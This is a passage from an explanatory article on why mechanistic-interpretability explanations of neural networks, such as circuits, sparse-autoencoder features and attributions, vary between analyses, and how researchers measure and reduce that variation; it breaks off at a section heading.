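# Why explanations from mechanistic interpretability are unstable, and how to measure and reduce the instability

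## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be unstable?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Engineers don't write the steps a network uses. The network learns them from data, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide this work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They want to use the resulting explanations to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, edit the systems, and predict how they will act in untested situations.

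Mechanistic interpretability produces explanations of a network, such as a list of the few dozen parts that let a model complete a certain type of sentence. An explanation is unstable to the degree that it changes in response to something that should not affect it. If a researcher repeats an analysis on a fresh batch of equivalent sentences and gets a noticeably different list, either the network handles the two batches differently or chance features of the sentences affected the list. Telling which happened requires some knowledge of what the parts are and how researchers identify them.

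### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is that the token comes next.

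Components pass information to each other through a shared channel, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each component takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. A head in layer 9 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2 directly, without that output passing through the layers in between. A connection from one component's output into a later component is called an edge. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because of its size. It has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

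### Three kinds of explanation

An input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it affected the output. The simplest way to get one is to cover part of the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that replaced pixels of an image with grey squares and recorded how the prediction changed. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a very small change in each part of the input. The literature often calls these scores feature attributions, which can be confusing because "feature" has a different meaning in work on sparse autoencoders.

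A sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains activations, the vectors that components produce and pass along on a given input. Networks appear to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so a single coordinate rarely has one clear meaning. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on describing such directions in words, an activation $h$ of $d$ numbers becomes a list of $m$ strengths,

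$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}),$$

with $m$ much larger than $d$ and most of the strengths at zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. A feature is one column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction, together with the strength at which it fires. A researcher who sees that a feature fires on French text and hardly anywhere else will label it "French".

A circuit is a small set of edges or components that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. It describes how information gets from the input words to the answer, whereas an input attribution covers only the words and an SAE feature describes what is present at one place in the network.

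Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs and attribution to components use the same few techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score. So a weakness in one technique, such as a gradient that happens to be near zero, can affect quite different kinds of explanations.

### From one sentence to a circuit

The standard example in circuit research is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name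 99.3% of the time. Circuit discovery scores edges or components and selects a circuit from them, with the aim of finding the ones that produce this preference.

The researcher begins by choosing a counterfactual input, an altered prompt that lacks the cue for the behaviour. Here the cue is the repeated "John", so Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The model now gives Mary and John roughly equal probability. The choice of counterfactual affects which components the researcher finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) goes through several alternatives for a sentence of this type. For instance, making Mary the giver instead of John reveals components that track either the identity or the position of the recipient, while replacing every name with an unrelated one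 reveals all the relevant components together. Components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common get no score. For example, a component that detects only that the next word should be a person's name does the same thing on both prompts.

The next step is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, then on the counterfactual, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, replacing one activation with its stored counterfactual value and recomputing everything downstream. To test a single edge, the researcher makes this replacement only in the input to one later component. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.9, for example, the edge has an importance score of 0.6.

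Patching can also place an activation from the original prompt into the counterfactual run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that needs both A and B. Breaking any of the three in the original run breaks the behaviour, so the test finds them all. Restoring A or B alone in the counterfactual run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the other is still wrong, so that test finds only C.

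Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small on 100 sentences would take more than three million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, replaces most of those runs with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the estimated score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

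where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (the logit difference with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. In words, the formula multiplies how much the signal changes by how sensitive the result is to that signal. Two forward runs and one backward run give scores for all edges at once. The catch is that the formula assumes a straight line. Where the output is insensitive close to the original prompt but responds further along, EAP gives the edge a score near zero. EAP-IG, the refinement by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient at several points (they settle on five) along the path from the counterfactual to the original.

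A score from one pair of prompts describes only that pair. To draw conclusions about the task, the researcher averages each edge's scores over many pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) explains that this average is an estimate of the edge's mean effect over all the sentences the researcher might have drawn, so it has sampling error, as an opinion poll does.

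Selection then turns thousands of graded scores into a decision to keep or drop each edge. The simplest rule keeps the $n$ edges with the largest scores. With $n = 100$, it keeps the edge ranked 100th and drops the one ranked 101st, even if their scores differ only in the third decimal place.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took another route with an algorithm they named ACDC. It starts from the complete network and works backwards from the output, testing the edges into each component one at a time:

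1. Replace the edge's activation with its counterfactual value, which removes its contribution.
2. Measure how far the predictions of the thinned network now lie from those of the full network, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the removal raised the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

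On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

Top-$n$ selection uses scores from an otherwise intact network, whereas ACDC tests each edge after others have already been removed. The methods give different results when either of two edges is enough on its own. Removing just one from the intact network changes nothing, so both score near zero and top-$n$ selection drops both. ACDC drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, because removing that one too would change the output. Which edge remains depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

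Someone still has to work out what the selected edges do. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, using a more targeted form of patching, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of these classes perform the main steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

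### What can change between two analyses

Repeating an analysis can give a different answer if the model, the interpretation tool, the prompts or the settings have changed. Reducing the instability caused by one of these changes often doesn't reduce the instability caused by the others.

Training a model starts from random numbers determined by a seed, so two runs that differ only in this model-training seed produce networks with different weights. If their circuits differ, the difference may be real, because the two explanations describe different networks. A better method would not, and should not, remove a real difference. Researchers can limit their claim to the network they studied, or look for what recurs across several networks.

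Explanations can also change when researchers retrain the interpretation tool. Training an SAE on the same model with a different seed can produce a partly different set of features. The model is unchanged, so it cannot be the cause. To reduce this instability, researchers have to change how they train the SAE or keep only the features that several training runs share. EAP and ACDC involve no training, so they have no training seed to vary.

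Changing the prompts can mean drawing a new sample of sentences from the same source or using a new wording. A new sample brings sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A new wording may change the mechanism the network uses. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, fixed wordings into which they inserted names, places and objects, and a network could in principle process some templates differently from others. If it does, a larger sample that mixes the templates only gives a more precise average of two mechanisms. It makes more sense to analyse each wording separately and then compare the results.

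The analyst's settings include the measure of performance, the choice between a mean and a median, the size of the circuit or the threshold $\tau$, and the form of ablation, meaning whether a removed edge carries zero, its average value or its value on a counterfactual. More data doesn't remove the instability these settings cause, because with enough sentences each combination of settings would converge on its own result. The analyst has to vary the settings and report which findings hold across them. It isn't always clear, though, whether a change in the circuit counts as instability. An analyst who makes the threshold stricter is still asking the same question, but changing the counterfactual changes the question, and it would be odd if the circuit never changed in response.

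### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

Comparing circuits calls for a number, and the usual one is the Jaccard index: the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. For edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$,

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits of 100 edges share 72, each has 28 edges of its own. That makes 72 + 28 + 28 = 128 edges that occur in at least one circuit, so the index is 72/128, or about 0.56. This is lower than the 72% overlap people would usually report.

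That example is close to what happens in practice. Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompt sets many times and ran circuit discovery on each set. The average index over three models and three tasks was 0.561. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 89 edges.

A value of 0.56 is far above chance. Two random sets of 100 edges out of GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share, on average, about a third of one edge. So the method is detecting something real about the network, but the details are unstable. The index also has limitations. A circuit of 50 edges that lies wholly inside one of 100 scores only 0.5, although the two are consistent, and an edge that barely qualified for a circuit counts as much as the most important one.

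### Stable, faithful and true

Stability concerns the agreement of explanations with one another. Faithfulness concerns their agreement with the model's behaviour: it measures how closely a circuit, run with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces what the full network does. Hanna and colleagues put it on a common scale as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full model's performance on the original prompts and $b'$ its performance on the counterfactual ones. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the originals and 0 on the counterfactuals, a circuit that reaches 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8.

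An explanation can be stable and wrong. A procedure that returned the same 100 edges for every task would have a perfect Jaccard index. Hanna and colleagues found a more realistic case when they ran EAP on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task requires. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, and those with 100 and 200 edges were empty after the researchers removed disconnected pieces. EAP makes no random choices once the prompts are fixed, so a second run on the same prompts would return the same faulty circuits.

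Different circuits can also be equally faithful to the same model. Wang and colleagues imagine a model containing two sub-circuits that share no edges, either of which can do the whole task. Each is faithful on its own but leaves out the other. A version of their real circuit without two of its seven classes of heads was also about as faithful as the full one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found no reliable evidence that the structural differences between the circuits reflected different computations. The extreme case is non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit all possible evidence equally well.

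A true explanation would describe what the network does, including the parts that matter only when others fail. Wang and colleagues found a 26-head circuit that was faithful on ordinary inputs. To test whether it was also complete, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found removals that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

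Repeating an experiment does not help with questions the experiment never asks. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, make this precise for the common practice of patching one component at a time. Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In the simplest case, when a researcher patches A, head B recomputes and its output follows a line $b = ma + c$. When the researcher patches B, head A stays at its ordinary value $a_0$. Now take any theory of how the model's answer depends on $a$ and $b$, and add to it some multiple of

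$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c).$$

The extra term is zero in both experiments, so the old and new theories fit every measurement equally well, however often the researcher repeats it. They disagree about what happens when both heads change together, so patching both at once can distinguish the theories. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations on an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover Head in the IOI circuit. They held the Name Mover's output fixed and altered the S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the Name Mover's contribution to the answer changed by 2.62% of its usual magnitude. They treat this result as exploratory, but the usual assumption seems to have been safe for that pair of heads.

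### Audits and edits

If an auditor uses a circuit or a set of features to argue that a model is safe, a second auditor with a different sample of prompts should reach the same conclusion, because the claim is about the model. Méloux and colleagues warn that relying on single, unstable results can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

Engineers who edit a network based on an unstable explanation may change the wrong parts. Suppose an engineer switches off the 100 edges of a circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour, but repeating the analysis on a second sample of prompts would have replaced 28 of those edges with others. The edit may leave part of the behaviour in place, and it may damage whatever else the 28 doubtful edges do. Even a perfectly stable circuit would not guarantee that the edit works. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads, the components with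 the clearest role in the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

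## Why do attribution methods disagree about what mattered?

The oldest evidence that attribution scores are unreliable comes from input attributions, especially on images. This evidence also matters for circuits, because researchers score circuit components with the same few techniques.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an input attribution for an image, with a score for every pixel. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested how stable these maps are on 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. Every pixel value was moved up or down by 8 at random, too little for a person to notice, and the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were compared before and after. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the top pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, for integrated gradients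 (which average the gradient along a path from a reference image) and for DeepLIFT (which passes the score backwards through the network). Perturbations designed to disturb the map changed it much more. In a picture of a trailer truck, they shifted the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the network rather than the methods. A gradient describes the network at one exact input. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every input. A deep network curves a lot, and tiny changes across thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the map. On this view, the maps before and after the change are each correct for their own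 image, and they differ because the network is that irregular. It is a mistake to read either map as the reason for the label.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a case where the method is clearly at fault. They added a constant to all the input data in a way that had no effect on the model, and numerous methods then gave misleading attributions. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a model outputs $2x$ and the input is 1. If we add 10 to all the data and change the model to $2(x - 10)$, every example gets the same output as before. The gradient is still 2, but a common score, the gradient multiplied by the input, rises from 2 to 22 because it depends on the choice of zero point for the data.

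### Different methods on one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the results conflict. When comparing results, the interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They mostly ignored the raw values, which have different meanings in different methods.

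Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that both methods rank in the same position. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the result depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

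Sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling-based methods until the scores settled or with far more samples than usual. The methods measure different things. Suppose a model outputs $3a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. The gradient ranks $a$ first, at 3 against 1, which is right if the question is which input has more effect per unit. If the question is which input contributed more to the total of 13, gradient times input is right to rank $b$ first, at 10 against 3. Readers can't choose between these rankings if a report says only which feature was "most important".

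Practitioners don't seem to choose on those grounds. In 86% of responses to a user study by the same team, they either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. That could help someone building a model from scratch, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing network, because it changes the network.

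### The impossibility theorem

Even a single method that gives the same scores every time may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that many people regard as virtues. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the input $x$ and the average output on a baseline $\mu$:

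$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

The baseline may be a single blank image or the whole training set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to $\delta$ around $x$, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two candidate behaviours. There are two assumptions:

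- The feature can take a continuous range of values around $x$, and the baseline gives some weight to nearby values more than $\delta$ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either candidate behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably sized networks with the common ReLU activation can do this when the candidate behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

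The conclusion is that for any decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over models. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives exactly $\text{specificity} = 1 - \text{sensitivity}$, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin flip.

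An example with one feature shows the reason. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 10, and suppose that $f(10) - f(0) = 5$. Completeness requires a score of 5, whether the model's output is rising at 10 or has peaked at 9 and is now falling. The score measures the total change from the baseline, but the user asked how the output changes near the input. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

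A worst-case result might not apply to networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds on each of eight datasets and tested the attributions on 20 examples per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change a feature and whether the feature mattered locally. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. They advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary.

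The theorem applies less directly to circuits than one might expect. Activation patching measures what happens when a component takes its counterfactual value, and in circuit discovery that value is the baseline. Patching therefore measures the effect of the full change from the component's original value to the baseline, which is what complete scores describe.

### Sampling noise in LIME and KernelSHAP

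Some attribution methods can give different explanations when run again on the same model and input. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that because the copies are random, each run fits the linear model to different data and can return different coefficients. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

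KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all the groups of other features it could join. With 16 features there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, such groups for each feature, so the method often samples them. It fills in the features that a group leaves out with values from a sample of other data rows, called the background.

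Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran this kind of analysis on fixed models with 100 background rows, a number the official SHAP tutorials commonly use. In one case, a credit model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. The first run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main factors. The second run, on the same model and applicant, gave savings, checking account and credit history instead.

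They then separated two sources of variation by changing either the seed used to train the model or the seed used to pick the background rows. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets, and the explainer's sampling caused more on larger ones. This makes sense if retrained models vary less when they have more data, while the explainer still draws only 100 rows. The measure of disagreement also mattered, because the ordinary distance between two lists of scores could be small even when the top feature had changed.

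More samples reduce the noise but take a lot of computing time. One of these configurations, with 9,000 people to explain, took about 24 hours on a single data-centre GPU. Replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages is faster, and Hwang and colleagues found that it made runs more alike, but the scores could end up far from those computed with the full background. Anyone comparing two explanations therefore needs to know how much one explainer's scores vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how far the scores move between explainer seeds and uses this as a noise floor for judging other differences.

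### Language models that differ only in their training seed

For language models, an analyst has to decide what to explain before considering sampling. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the "prediction" could be the logit of one token, the probability of a whole sequence or the correctness of the answer. The units that receive scores could be anything from fragments of words to whole documents. The clearest measurement of seed effects comes from classifiers, which avoid part of this difficulty because they output a single label.

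Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model on each of several datasets, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. The copies differed only in their training seed, which set the order of the examples, the neurons that training switched off at random and the starting weights of the final classification layer. The researchers kept copies with equivalent accuracy and texts that all these copies labelled the same way. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, involves no random choices, so any variation had to come from the models. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models.

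The models agreed almost perfectly on a trivial task, where the label of a ten-word sentence depended on whether it contained "John" or "James". Shuffling the words lowered the agreement slightly. In another version, "John" marked one class, and sentences in the other class had a random word in its place. The average correlation for the second class fell to about 0.7, although every model still classified perfectly. The reason for that label was the absence of "John", but the method can only score words that are present. It therefore spread the relevance over words that had little to do with the decision, in a different way for each model. The variation came from the models, but a method that could represent an absence might not have shown it.

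The type of task had the largest effect. Loncour and colleagues found a significant gap in stability between sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. They suspect that vocabulary is enough to tell the abstracts apart, while recognising opinion depends on relations between words. The texts also differed in length and language, so the cause isn't certain. All the copies of a model started from the same pretrained weights, so training from scratch with different seeds would probably produce larger differences.

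Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, did train networks from scratch, though on tabular data and images. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and compared the attributions of networks that gave the same answer. On the tabular data, the top features generally overlapped less when the networks differed in initial weights than when they differed in the order of examples or in dropout (the random switching-off of neurons). On images, the three sources had more similar effects.

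Retraining can change the ranking of features when two of them carry nearly the same information, because one seed may produce a model that relies on the first and another seed a model that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. (Completeness means something different in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.) If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, any fixed order is wrong about one of them. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but leaves interchangeable features tied. That average describes the training procedure, so an auditor can't use it to determine which feature one deployed model uses.

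Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that an attribution is correct either. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks at which word gets the top score in thousands of inputs to fine-tuned language models. Some attribution methods were biased towards certain words or positions in the text, and these biases recurred across seeds even where the seeds disagreed with each other. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in most of the tests. A researcher who keeps only what all the seeds share could therefore keep the method's bias.

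### Three formulas for scoring an internal component

Scores for components and edges involve a similar choice of definition. Let the input move in a straight line from the counterfactual $x_0$ to the original $x_1$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Let $a$ be one number in the activation that an edge carries, and let $M$ be the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. An edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers it carries.

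In this notation, the EAP score is

$$S_{\text{EAP}} = [a(x_1) - a(x_0)]\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{one endpoint}}.$$

Descriptions of the method differ on where to take the gradient. Méloux and colleagues take it at the original input, while *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes taking it at the counterfactual.

EAP-IG uses the average gradient instead:

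$$S_{\text{IG}} = [a(x_1) - a(x_0)] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\, d\alpha.$$

CEAP, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, uses a quantity called conductance. At each point it multiplies the gradient by the speed at which the activation is changing there:

$$S_{\text{cond}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

If the activation changed at a constant speed, the last two formulas would give the same number. Its speed usually varies because the layers before it are nonlinear.

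For example, suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. Branch one computes $y = x^2$ and outputs $y^2$. Branch two outputs $0.8x$. Patching branch one, by holding $y$ at its starting value of 0, lowers the final output by 1. Patching branch two lowers it by 0.8, so branch one matters more by this measure.

For branch one, the gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is $2y$, which equals $2x^2$. The total change in $y$ is 1, so integrated gradients give

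$$1 \times \int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Conductance also includes the speed of $y$, which is $2x$, and gives

$$\int_0^1 2x^2 \cdot 2x\,dx = \int_0^1 4x^3\,dx = 1.$$

A single gradient gives 0 at the start of the path, where $2y = 0$, and 2 at the end. Branch two is a straight line, so it scores 0.8 under every formula.

| | True effect | Single gradient at $x=0$ | Single gradient at $x=1$ | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
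|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch one | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Branch two | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients put the branches in the wrong order. In the first half of the path, where the gradient is small, $y$ rises only from 0 to 0.25. It rises from 0.25 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is large. Integrated gradients count both halves equally, so they give too much weight to the first half, where $y$ changes little. If a circuit had room for only one of these branches, EAP-IG would select the weaker one, while EAP would select either, depending on the endpoint.

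### The theorem on additive order preservation

Wu and colleagues turn this into a general requirement, additive order preservation, for any function that is a sum of separate branches. A scoring method meets the requirement if, whenever patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first branch gets the score with the larger absolute value. They prove that conductance meets it and integrated gradients doesn't.

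Conductance agrees with patching when the output is a sum of branches. The gradient with respect to one branch's activation then depends only on that branch's own function $f_b$, so summing the gradient times the change in activation along the path gives the total change in $f_b$ between the endpoints, whatever route the activation took. Patching the branch measures the same change.

One counterexample is enough to show that integrated gradients can rank branches in the wrong order, and the branches above would do. Wu and colleagues use a different pair, made of straight segments, in which the true effects are 2/3 and 1 but integrated gradients give 10/9 and 1. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.) The method overrates the weaker branch here but underrates the stronger one in the example above, so no simple correction would fix both.

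The theorem covers sums, and a transformer is only partly a sum. Components add their outputs together in the residual stream, but later components combine those outputs nonlinearly. Suppose the output is $y_1 y_2 + 0.8x$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ both equal $x$. Patching either $y_1$ or $y_2$ removes the whole product, so each has an effect of 1, against 0.8 for the last term. Conductance splits the credit for the product and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which reverses the order again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of mixing branches may need other requirements, but they defend theirs as a minimum, arguing that any smooth function looks like a sum when the changes are small.

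In practice the integral also has to be approximated by a finite sum, and a rough approximation can lose the guarantee that holds for the exact integral. Wu and colleagues divide the path into $K$ equal steps and multiply the gradient at the start of each step by the change in the activation during that step. With $K = 5$, the number of steps Hanna and colleagues settled on for EAP-IG, conductance gives branch one a score of 0.736, still below 0.8. With the 200 steps Wu and colleagues use, the score is 0.993.

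### Does conductance make circuits more stable?

The theorem concerns whether scores are in the right order, not whether they stay the same on new data. Wu and colleagues expect conductance to improve stability too, because they regard integrated gradients as a noisy approximation to it, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

The experiment used about 10,000 prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. Four subsets of 1,000 prompts were drawn from each set. CEAP and EAP-IG were run on every subset, and the Jaccard index was computed for each of the six pairs of circuits. This was repeated for a range of circuit sizes on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Prompts from different templates were kept separate because a model may use different circuits for different wordings.

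CEAP's circuits overlapped more than those of EAP-IG in some settings and about equally in others. The experiment is fairly small, since its six pairs are drawn from only four circuits and so are not independent measurements. Still, CEAP did at least as well across models of quite different sizes while using the same amount of compute, so stability gives little reason to prefer EAP-IG. The gain applies only to variation caused by resampling prompts from the same source.

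CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. For GPT-2 XL on subject–verb agreement, it reached a given level of faithfulness with smaller circuits on nearly all the templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Both methods score edges along a path on which the whole network responds to the changing input. A faithfulness test then fixes all the excluded edges at their counterfactual values, so the activations of the remaining edges no longer follow the path that produced their scores. A method can therefore describe the intact network better without better predicting how the network behaves when most of its edges are fixed. The test does rule out the possibility that CEAP's circuits are stable because they have nothing to do with the task.

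Unlike these three formulas, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its component scores, so it has a training seed. The paper reports how well the selected components recover the model's performance for three seeds. For IOI on GPT-2, the results were almost identical, with a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.009. For the harder set of ARC science questions on a Llama model, the seed used for the headline results scored 2.99, while the mean of the three was 2.50 and the standard deviation was 0.43. These figures measure only performance, so they don't show whether the seeds select the same components.

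## Where does variation enter when a circuit is discovered?

A better scoring formula improves only one step of circuit discovery. The scores still come from a limited number of prompts, and the researcher still has to turn them into a list of edges. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) analyze the variance across the whole procedure.

### What an importance score estimates

The analysis starts from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is the activation that an edge $e$ carries. For a prompt $x$ and its counterfactual $x'$, the exact importance score is

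$$s_e(x, x') = M(x) - M(x \mid e \leftarrow x'),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's performance on the prompt, such as the logit difference, and the last term is its performance on the same prompt when $e$ carries its value from the counterfactual.

This is the edge's effect for one pair of prompts. The replacement might lower the logit difference by 0.9 in an IOI sentence about a store, but by only 0.3 in one about a school. A different name in the counterfactual could change the result again. The two numbers differ because the network relies on the edge more in the first sentence than in the second. Patching runs the real network, so neither number contains any measurement error.

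In the same notation, the mean effect over the whole task and the average that estimates it from $n$ pairs are

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[s_e(x, x')], \qquad \bar{s}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i, x'_i).$$

Selection then keeps the edges with the largest $|\bar{s}_e|$. A researcher who knew every true mean $\mu_e$ would get the same circuit every time. Circuits found from samples vary around that one because each sample average $\bar{s}_e$ differs from $\mu_e$ by sampling error.

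### The spread of scores from prompt to prompt

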